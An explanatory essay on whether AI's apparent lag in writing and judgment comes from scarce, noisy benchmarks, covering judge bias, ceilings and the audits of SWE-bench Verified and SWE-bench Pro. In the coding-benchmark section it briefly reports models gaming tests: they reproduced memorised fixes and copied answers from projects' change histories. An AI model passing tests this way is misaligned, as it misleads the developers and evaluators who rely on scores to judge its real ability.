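# Whether scarce benchmarks explain AI's apparent lag in writing, advice and judgment

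## The apparent lag and three explanations for it

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in answer to requests. People use the same model to prove theorems, write software, draft a speech or ask whether to take a job. Progress across these uses looks uneven. In mathematics and programming, models have gone in a few years from school exercises to open research problems. In writing, advice and practical judgment, many regular users report far smaller gains, and some report none. But machines can mark work in mathematics and programming, unlike work in the other areas, so part of the difference may come from the marking.

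November 2026 supplied a sharp example of the contrast. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are spread along the number line that had defeated mathematicians since 1859. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code, and a day later two independent groups announced "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. That same month Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, celebrated the proof in a Thanksgiving issue and in the same issue's table of contents gave the state of AI writing one line: AIs "remain remarkably bad at it". (Users quoted further down disagreed about which of the newest models, if any, writes well.)

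The complaint about writing is older than that. In *Why AI Isn't Getting Better at Writing*, Romero (2025) used the subtitle "The trendline is a plateau". Romero had once accepted the usual reply to AI's critics, that the trend matters more than what a model can do today. Chess, mathematics and coding had borne this out, but writing looked like an exception. This was a reader's impression, unsupported by measurements, but it was a claim about the rate of improvement, not just the quality of the prose.

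Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a broader version in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They were writing about AI research rather than prose. Their evidence is an experiment that the three ran with a larger team, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026). The team gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to AI agents, which are models set up to work through long tasks on their own. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both outright.

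AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' failures mostly to poor judgment. The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. When criticized, they added caveats and carried on. However, the sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A single round of testing also measures the gap on only one date, so it cannot show that the gap is growing.

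The remark about a chasm is part of a broader view held by Kapoor and colleagues. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly it affects society. They want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular view, and they recruited collaborators for the experiment, not all of whom share it.

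### Benchmarks, checkable tasks and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare models. AIME 2025, for example, has 15 questions from an American high-school mathematics competition, and a model's score is the number it answers correctly.

A checkable task is one whose result a machine can score automatically and with little effort, such as a programming exercise. Reading a stranger's code to decide whether it works is tedious, but as Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, anyone with a good set of test cases can run the code against them and find out quickly. Somebody has to prepare the test cases first, but each check after that takes almost no effort. The Riemann proof was also checkable by machine. Alpöge wrote it for Lean, a program that verifies each step of an argument, and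 Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed it on his own computer, as Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. People still had to make sure that the statement at the top of the file was the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean cannot do that. The proof had been checked, but nobody had a readable explanation of it. Alpöge held back the written draft of more than 250,000 machine-generated pages, which he considered unreadable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

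Many tasks take longer to check than to do. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks that can be checked automatically, rewarding it whenever an attempt passes. For a competition math problem, the model produces many solutions, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and the training makes whatever led to the right answers more likely next time. Because no person needs to read the solutions, a developer can repeat the cycle an enormous number of times.

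### Where "jagged" comes from

An uneven profile of abilities is usually called "jagged", a word that comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on management consultants first circulated in September 2023 and formally published in March 2026. In the experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group first did one task unaided to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it. About half developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as listing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The others used figures and interviews to work on a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would need human guidance.

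GPT-4 helped the consultants a great deal on the shoe task. On a scale of 1 to 10, human graders gave an average of 4.4 to the unaided consultants, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those with GPT-4 and instruction. It hurt them on the business problem, where 84% of the unaided consultants got the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and instruction. Yet the coherence scores for those same answers rose from 5.9 to 6.9 to 7.3, so a grader who looked only at coherence would have concluded that GPT-4 had helped.

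Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that looked about equally hard to the consultants fell on opposite sides of it. They were studying people working with AI. Later writers applied the word to the models themselves, and a model's capability is now called jagged when it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

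In 2023, AI's relative strengths were nearly the opposite of those people describe today. Dell'Acqua and colleagues placed writing and generating ideas inside the frontier of AI's abilities, and gave basic mathematics as an example of something difficult for some models. Three years later, a model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This gives some reason to suspect that mathematics has improved faster, but the comparison is loose, because "inside the frontier" meant only that GPT-4 improved a consultant's press release, and writing good prose is harder than that.

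### Lower level, slower gain, lower reliability

Someone who says that AI lags at writing may mean that its writing is worse than its mathematics, improving more slowly, or less dependable from one request to the next, and in practice one of these can be true without the others.

Level and gain are the easiest to confuse. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose putting different skills on one scale by comparing the model with people. For each task they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores:

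z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Morris and colleagues cap extreme values so that one superhuman result does not outweigh the rest. The spread of the z values across tasks then gives a single index of how jagged the model is. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a z of 1.99 in mathematics, on AIME 2025, and −1.02 on a test of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has values of 2.29 and 0.47. Visual reasoning was still the weaker skill, but it gained about 1.5 standard deviations while mathematics gained 0.3, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. A skill can therefore be behind and catching up. Mathematics also had little room to improve, since a perfect 15 on AIME would have given a z of only 2.50. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration of the method, with real data for those two skills only. Using the method for writing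 or advice would first require a score worth standardizing.

AI sometimes also performs better in areas where it is said to lag. OpenAI estimated that between August and October 2026 its agents completed 69% of communication tasks in its own research work without human help, compared with 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An adequate status update is presumably easier to produce than adequate infrastructure, which is one problem with comparing levels across skills. OpenAI's figures for change over time combine all the categories, showing a rise from 23% in March to 46% in October on assignments of two to four hours.

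Reliability is a separate issue. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, safe where the spans are short and dangerous where they are long. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing spends 80% of the way on the long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the person still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. By this analogy, a model can get better everywhere and still surprise its users with failures. Some tests measure reliability directly. The physics benchmark CritPt has a stricter score that counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right four times out of five. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail at complex physics tasks* reported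 that results fell sharply under that rule in late 2025.

The main question here is whether models have improved less at writing, advice and judgment than at mathematics and coding over the same period. Evidence of how well or how reliably models perform helps answer this only if someone has taken the same measurement on models from different dates.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the lag is real, in which case better tests would confirm that models have improved less at writing, advice and judgment. Developers' choices about where to spend their effort could be the cause. In January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded of the writing in GPT-5.2 that "we just screwed that up", and said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, Futurism reported. Altman presented this as a trade-off for one release, with better writing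 to follow, so his remark is evidence that writing can slip while other skills advance, but weaker evidence of a lasting trend.

Signs of the lag also appear in the text itself. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions known to slow readers down. Leading models overused several of them relative to paraphrases: rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, and clauses that omit "that". The effect was smaller in essays than in conversation, and it varied by model. Counting constructions doesn't require anyone to judge whether the prose is good. Clark and colleagues interpret the counts as a result of training that favors mathematics, code and reasoning over communication. On judgment, Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's newest flagship model as having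 "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

The measurement explanation is that models have improved at these skills too, but the available tests are too few or too poor to show it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while much real work is none of these, and people may not agree afterwards on whether it was done well. Scores will stay flat despite real improvement if judges cannot tell good work from excellent work, or if good answers already score near the top of the scale. Prizes do not solve this problem. In *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* (The Algorithmic Bridge, November 2026), Romero worried that AI might win literary awards without first becoming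 a great writer, because the judges would fail to notice.

Some of the strongest statements of a real lag are open to this objection. *Infinite midwit*, an April 2026 essay from Experimental History, separates "objective" intelligence, which applies to problems with verifiable answers, from "subjective" intelligence, which applies to questions such as how to live. It claims that the hole in AI's abilities is as big as it was in 2022, but also that every intelligence test measures only the objective kind. If that is right, no test could have shown the hole shrinking, and the claim that it has stayed the same size rests on the author's own judgment.

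The common-cause explanation is that writing, advice and judgment are hard to check, which both makes benchmarks for them scarce and slows their training. The lag would then be real as well as poorly measured. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. On this account, training goes best when everyone agrees what a good answer is, checking one takes seconds, a machine can check many at once, the check tracks true quality closely, and answers can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Wei adds that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. Writing a short story and giving advice about a marriage both fail at least the first and fourth, and it may take years to learn whether the advice was good.

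However, Wei's evidence doesn't show that progress has been slower on tasks that are hard to verify. He supports the law by noting that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them, but that record includes hardly any hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. A better test would be to give a hard-to-verify skill a usable score, train models on it, and see whether the skill improves or only the score. In October 2026, Mowshowitz remarked in *AI #189* that AIs are good at "the type of research taste we can measure". This is consistent with the common-cause explanation, but also with models having had research taste all along and somebody only later building a test for it.

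All three explanations can be partly true. Suppose, using invented numbers on a common scale, that AI gains 2 points in mathematics and 1.2 in writing over some period, but writing tests show a gain of only 0.5. The apparent lag is 1.5 points, of which 0.8 is real and 0.7 comes from the tests. If the lack of an easy way to check writing had both slowed training and made the tests less sensitive, this common cause would account for the whole 1.5.

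## How weak measurement can hide progress or invent it

In the common-cause explanation, how easily people can check a skill affects both the supply of benchmarks for it and the reward available in training. The reward affects the model's ability, and a published score depends on that ability and on the quality of the test.

Benchmarks can also affect training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, in December 2025, that he had largely lost trust in benchmarks because they are "almost by construction verifiable environments", which makes it easy for developers to build training tasks that closely resemble them. After a new test is released, models may therefore improve at the skill it measures, or only score higher on the test.

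Statisticians would call checkability a confounder here. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, start from sets of variables that, once held fixed, leave only the true effect of the cause on the outcome. A variable that precedes the cause is a confounder if it belongs to such a set and no smaller part of the set would be enough. They reject the looser definition, which counts anything associated with both the supposed cause and its supposed effect, because adjusting for some of those variables adds bias.

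Mathematics has many good benchmarks and large measured gains, while writing has few good benchmarks and small measured gains. The supply of benchmarks may itself cause some of this difference in gains. But some of it arises because skills that are easier to check get more benchmarks and are also easier to reward in training, which improves ability and raises scores. Comparing only equally checkable skills would remove this second part, which would otherwise remain, so checkability meets the strict definition of a confounder. It would still meet that definition if there were other confounders, but the comparison would need to hold those fixed too. Commercial demand could be one, because it draws both benchmarks and training effort to coding. Holding the amount of training reward fixed instead of checkability would also remove part of the benchmarks' own effect if developers train on tasks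 that resemble the benchmarks.

In practice, hardly anyone can make the comparison. Such adjustments assume that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*). Here, that would require hard-to-check skills with plenty of good benchmarks, and Wei expects benchmarks for such skills to struggle to become popular. More scores of the existing kind will therefore not settle the question. Somebody has to pay for careful judgment of a skill that machines cannot score, or build a training reward for it.

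### Judges who miss real gains

Tests of writing often use pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two texts and picks the better one. The judge can be a person or, far more cheaply, a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares the output of other models. Suppose that a new model's text is truly better than the old model's in 80% of pairs, and that the judge picks the better text with probability q, whichever model wrote it. The new model wins a comparison if its text is better and the judge notices, or if its text is worse and the judge makes a mistake:

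observed win rate = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5 + (2q − 1)(0.8 − 0.5)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a more general formula, which allows for a judge that is better at recognizing wins than losses.

The observed win rate is the true 80% with a perfect judge, 50% with a judge who flips a coin, and 56% at q = 0.60. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that the best model agreed with experts about 60% of the time when choosing between research proposals, and put human experts at 77%. At q = 0.77, the observed win rate is about 66%.

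Leaderboards often convert win rates into Elo ratings, the relative scores used in chess. The difference between two ratings is 400 × log₁₀(win rate / loss rate), so a true win rate of 80% gives a lead of 241 points. The judge with 77% accuracy reduces this lead to 117 points, and the judge with 60% accuracy reduces it to 42. At 53.9%, the average accuracy that *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports for model judges of writing, the lead would be only 16 points.

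Judging more pairs does not correct for the judge's mistakes. With 100 pairs and q = 0.60, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points on either side of 56%. With 10,000 pairs it is about 1 point, so the test would put the win rate between 55% and 57% when the true rate is 80%. The margin of error accounts for chance in which pairs were selected, but not for errors in judging them.

The remedy is to find out how often the judge is right and undo the shrinkage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

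true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the chance that the judge recognizes a win for the new model, and q₀ is the chance that it recognizes a loss. With both at 0.60 and an observed rate of 0.56, the result is 0.16 / 0.20, or the correct 80%. However, dividing by 0.20 multiplies any error in the observed rate by five. Overestimating the judge's accuracy as 0.65 would also change the result, to 70%.

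To measure the judge's accuracy, people have to mark a sample of the same texts by hand. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a much better judge (q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9), about 200 human-marked examples are needed to get the 95% interval below 10 points. When *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applied the 1978 formula to real comparisons between models, the intervals were too wide to be much use, although three newer methods did better. All of these methods still depend on human marking, the expense that model judges are supposed to avoid.

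### Judges who favor one side

Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions pull the win rate toward 50%, while mistakes that favor one side can push it to any value. *Writing a discussion section*, a guide for health researchers, makes the same point about studies of whether depression is linked to lung cancer. If patients with and without cancer are equally likely to misreport depression, the measured link shrinks. If cancer patients are especially likely to report depression they do not have, perhaps to express a need for care, the measured link may grow.

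Suppose the new model writes no better than the old one, so each has the better text in half of the pairs, but the new model's texts are longer and the judge prefers longer texts. The judge picks the new model's text in 80% of the pairs where it is better and in 60% of the pairs where it is worse. The new model then wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the comparisons, a lead of 147 Elo points without any improvement. This judge is right in 60% of pairs, as was the judge who turned 241 points into 42. A judge's overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a writing score is too high or too low.

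There is evidence that model judges favor AI writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a model judge rate stories by human and AI authors on 11 aspects of creativity, without telling them who wrote each story. The people found the two sets largely indistinguishable, with a few differences in favor of the AI stories, while the model judge strongly preferred the AI stories. The study did not compare old models with new ones, so it does not show that anyone has overstated progress. But if newer models write more in the style that model judges favor, their scores will rise even if readers see no improvement.

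Model judges may be attracted partly by length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' wordiness ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This suggests that model judges rely on length more than people do, though it doesn't show that they prefer longer answers.

Evaluators often use several judges and show each pair of answers in both orders. These precautions correct for differences between judges or between presentations, but not for any bias that all the judges share. If judges were right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five would be right 68% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that model judges' mistakes are not independent enough to produce this gain. One small model was right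 46.3% of the time alone, and a jury of five copies of it was right 48.2% of the time. That model did no better than guessing, though, so voting could not have helped much. Stronger models were still biased, but less so. Swapping the order of the two answers changed their verdicts 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 32% for the small model.

Biased judging can even reverse a ranking. Fiedler had model judges mark two models' answers to questions from a benchmark that has an answer key, so the true scores were known. A judge's quality can be summarized as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judging. In biology, one judge's quality was 0.09 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' biology scores as if the judging had been equally good led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

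Upgrading a leaderboard's judge can also change scores when the models haven't changed. In the earlier example, replacing a judge that is 60% accurate with one that is 77% accurate would raise the new model's win rate from 56% to 66%.

### Tests that run out of room

Automatic marking in mathematics and coding avoids most of these problems, but has one of its own, because the best models often get nearly everything right. Testers commonly describe the relation between ability and score by a logistic curve:

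score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the test. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If x rises by two units, from −1 to 1, the score goes from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46 points. If it rises by the same two units from 3 to 5, the score goes from 95% to 99%, a gain of only 4.

Ceilings therefore hide progress in mathematics and coding, and make the lag in writing look smaller than it is. This effect can outweigh the errors of a poor judge, which shrink the measured gains in writing. Suppose both skills improve by two units. The mathematics test is marked perfectly but is near its ceiling, so the score rises by only 4 points. The writing test is in mid-range, and a judge with 60% accuracy passes or fails each text, so a true rise from 27% to 73% is measured as a rise from about 45% to 55%. Writing would seem to be improving more than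 twice as fast as mathematics, even though its test is much worse.

Many tests no longer separate the best models well. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. For each one, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference chance would produce. It used this ratio, R, to compute a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which means the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

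The 29 benchmarks had not necessarily reached their ceilings, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five models that all scored around 30% would also get a high index. They call this stagnation, and say that it can come from the models, from noise, or from a test that is not sensitive enough. On a writing benchmark, stagnation could therefore mean that models have stopped improving or that the benchmark is failing to detect their progress, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The 31 benchmarks that asked for free-form answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed answer choices, while benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

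### Which tests people build

When models approach the maximum score on a mathematics benchmark, somebody usually builds a harder one. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that test-makers choose tasks that will separate current models from those expected soon. Scores on a new mathematics test therefore start low and rise quickly over the next few models. Replacing a writing test is slower and more expensive if people have to judge the answers. Progress in mathematics may therefore look faster partly because its tests are replaced so often.

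The newer tests may also be more sensitive. According to the essay, benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. On the logistic curve, that would turn the mid-range gain from 27% to 73% into a gain from 18% to 82%, even if the models had learned the same things. Many of these tests covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the newest models had trained on. The essay suggests that this may explain part of an apparent acceleration in 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, but concedes that the data would also fit a real acceleration.

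Selection probably also affects the existing tests of writing. Grammar, length and whether the text followed the instructions are among the easiest things to score. A benchmark built from these could show steady progress while the prose stayed just as dull.

### Why gains in two skills have no common unit

Even perfect tests would not let us compare progress across fields by counting points. If a model rose from 40% to 60% in mathematics and from 40% to 50% in writing, its mathematics would not necessarily have improved twice as much, because the number of points gained depends on how many problems of each difficulty the builders happened to include. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts benchmarks with temperature. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a benchmark point may not represent the same amount of improvement.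 Somebody who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets four, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

Human performance is one possible common scale. The z values of Morris and colleagues use it, and percentiles are a simpler version. A model might rise from the 50th to the 90th percentile of people in mathematics and from the 50th to the 70th in writing. But the size of each step depends on how much people differ in that skill and on which people the testers choose. A model that writes better than most adults may still write worse than most novelists. Percentiles also stop at 100, so they can't show the difference between winning a school competition and proving the Riemann hypothesis. IQ scores have no such limit, but test makers set the intervals by fitting people's ranks to a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from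 115 to 130 are equal only by convention.

Anyone who can compare two outputs can calculate a model's win rate over its predecessor, without a human baseline. The win rate also has a real unit, since doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. But it depends on how reliably the judge can see a difference as well as on how big the difference is. The essay imagines a worker, Alice, who is 10% more productive than another, Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will pick Alice almost every time, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will often pick Bob. Automatic marking of mathematics is like the first employer and most judging of prose is closer to the second, so equal improvements in the two skills would produce unequal win rates.

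Human working time looks more promising because an hour is the same length in every profession. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The figure was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured ability directly, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The essay argues that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so each doubling may reflect an equal increase in difficulty.

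Time is an even worse measure for writing and advice. A programmer who spends longer on a task is usually doing a bigger task, but a writer may spend the extra hours improving the same page, and good advice can take a minute to give. To decide whether a model had succeeded at a four-hour writing task, somebody would have to judge whether the result was as good as four hours of a person's work, which brings back all the difficulties with judges. The essay's author thinks money may be the least bad measure, since the price people will pay for an upgrade reflects how much it is worth to them, even if it doesn't measure how much more the model can do.

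Some claims about the lag need no common unit. If writing has reached a plateau, as Romero suspected, it has fallen behind every skill that has kept improving, whatever scale is used. (A test with a poor judge can't establish a plateau, because its scores would stay nearly flat even if writing improved.) Very unequal changes can also be obvious without a unit, just as most people would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do. But a claim that mathematics has improved three times as fast as writing depends entirely on the choice of scale.

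### What each explanation predicts

Careful human judging improves the test without changing the models. If good readers compare texts from old and new models and find large gains that the automatic scores did not show, the measurement explanation gains support. If they find only small gains, the lag is real, but the result does not show whether the common-cause explanation is right or the lag has some other origin.

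New benchmarks could do the same on a larger scale. *rip classic benchmarks*, by Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the ECI, suggests entering AI work wherever people already judge one another's writing, such as short-story contests, law reviews and the best-paper awards at machine-learning conferences. Such a test can measure past progress only if it includes older models. If scores rise after it is published, developers may simply have started training for it.

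Training a model on a new reward is the best way to find out whether a skill has lagged because it is hard to check. If it has, a usable reward should improve the skill quickly, and readers who had no part in the reward should notice. But almost any serious training would also help if writing fell behind because companies put their effort elsewhere, as Altman said of GPT-5.2. An experiment would therefore have to compare the new reward with an equal amount of effort on older methods.

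| Explanation | Careful human judges compare old and new models | A sensitive new benchmark includes older models | Developers train on a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real lag | Small gains, even when the judging is good | Small gains | Clear improvement if neglect was the cause, but older methods would do as well with the same effort; otherwise little improvement |
| Measurement | Large gains that existing scores missed | Large gains between models already released | No unusual improvement, because the skill was already advancing |
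| Common cause | Larger gains than existing scores show, but still a lag | Larger gains than existing scores show, but still a lag; faster progress once developers can train on similar tasks | Fast improvement, beyond what older methods achieve, which independent readers confirm |

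## What the record of mathematics and coding tests shows

Automatic marking should work better in coding than almost anywhere else, so the history of the best-known coding benchmark is a good guide to how far to trust the scores that AI's writing seems to lag behind.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench came out in 2023, with tasks taken from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the original bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. A computer then runs tests that failed until the human repair, along with tests that already passed before it, and the fix counts only if it passes all of them.

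Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers to each. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software issues. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, collected the scores that followed:

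| Date | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

The score rose by about 2.5 points a month in both the first ten months and the last eight. Kaliaperumal instead tracks the odds of solving a problem, which multiplied by about 5.8 a year. On that scale progress sped up, with the odds roughly tripling in the first ten months and rising almost tenfold in the last eight. Some scores come from developers and others from independent testers, who use different set-ups. Better prompting and set-up (elicitation) can also raise a score without a better model. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group significantly upgraded its set-up for this benchmark in February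 2026.

That same month OpenAI gave up on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's 2025 models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. Most often the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In other cases the tests covered several bugs but the description mentioned only one.

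The second problem was that models had memorized some of the answers. The benchmark's bugs and their repairs are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem, for up to 15 rounds, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced one repair, with the exact line numbers, from only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning used information from a later version of the software, which included a detail that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

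The two faults push scores in opposite directions. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, so a model that wrote good fixes and had never seen the answers should score roughly 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, which means it failed only 15 problems and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Lucky guesses at names may explain some of those passes, but memory of the published fixes is a more likely explanation for most of them.

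Bad tests cannot account for the rise, because it remains when the 82 flawed problems are excluded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 245 problems in 2024, so it solved at most 59% of the 418 that remain. Claude Opus 5 solved at least 403 of them, or 96%. Memorization could account for part of the rise, because the sound problems come from the same public code.

### The replacements

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks and a separate review by human engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five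 months after making it.

Some of these faults make the test too easy. The human reviewers thought the most common fault, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, was tests that could miss an incomplete fix. Estimates of the damage vary. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the answers from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

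By August 2026 other coding tests had taken over, and top scores on some of them were also nearing the maximum. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, Kaliaperumal reports a best score of 91.9%, from GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that uses several agents at once. Top scores on Frontier-Bench were still no higher than 64%. General knowledge tests remained useful for longer. MMLU, a large set of academic multiple-choice questions, could be used to tell models apart for about four years, compared with roughly two for SWE-bench Verified.

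OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. It points to GDPval, where professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results, a method OpenAI calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. On another leaderboard, developers vote on web pages without knowing which model built them. Coding is starting to need the human judging that writing has always needed, because automated tests that worked well when models could fix half the bugs became much less useful once models could fix nearly all of them.

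Faults of this kind are common in checkable tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review led by the Oxford Internet Institute, 29 experts examined 445 papers on benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether one model's lead over another was real or due to chance. The review also found benchmarks whose scores depended on something other than the skill being tested. For example, a model can solve a logic puzzle but lose the mark for laying out the answer wrongly, even when a machine applies the scoring rule without error.

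### What people use models for, and what the tests cover

Mathematics and coding at least have tests whose merits can be debated. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) examines how well benchmarks match what people do with language models. Miller and Tang took work tasks from a study of Danish workers, kept those that ChatGPT could plausibly help finish in half the time, and sorted them into six kinds of use. They then checked these uses against more than four million requests to Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic had matched to a standard list of occupational tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks made up just over half of the requests, and Miller and Tang assigned each of these tasks by hand to one or more of the six uses.

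They started with about 20 benchmarks that seven leading developers cited when releasing models, then searched more widely for others that could fill the gaps.

| Use | Share of the top tasks' usage (uses overlap) | Benchmarks found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Several, including SWE-bench Verified |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generation (drafting text, ideas) | 25.5% | Two, neither among those developers usually cited |
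| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Several |
| Summarization | 16.6% | Two |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | None |

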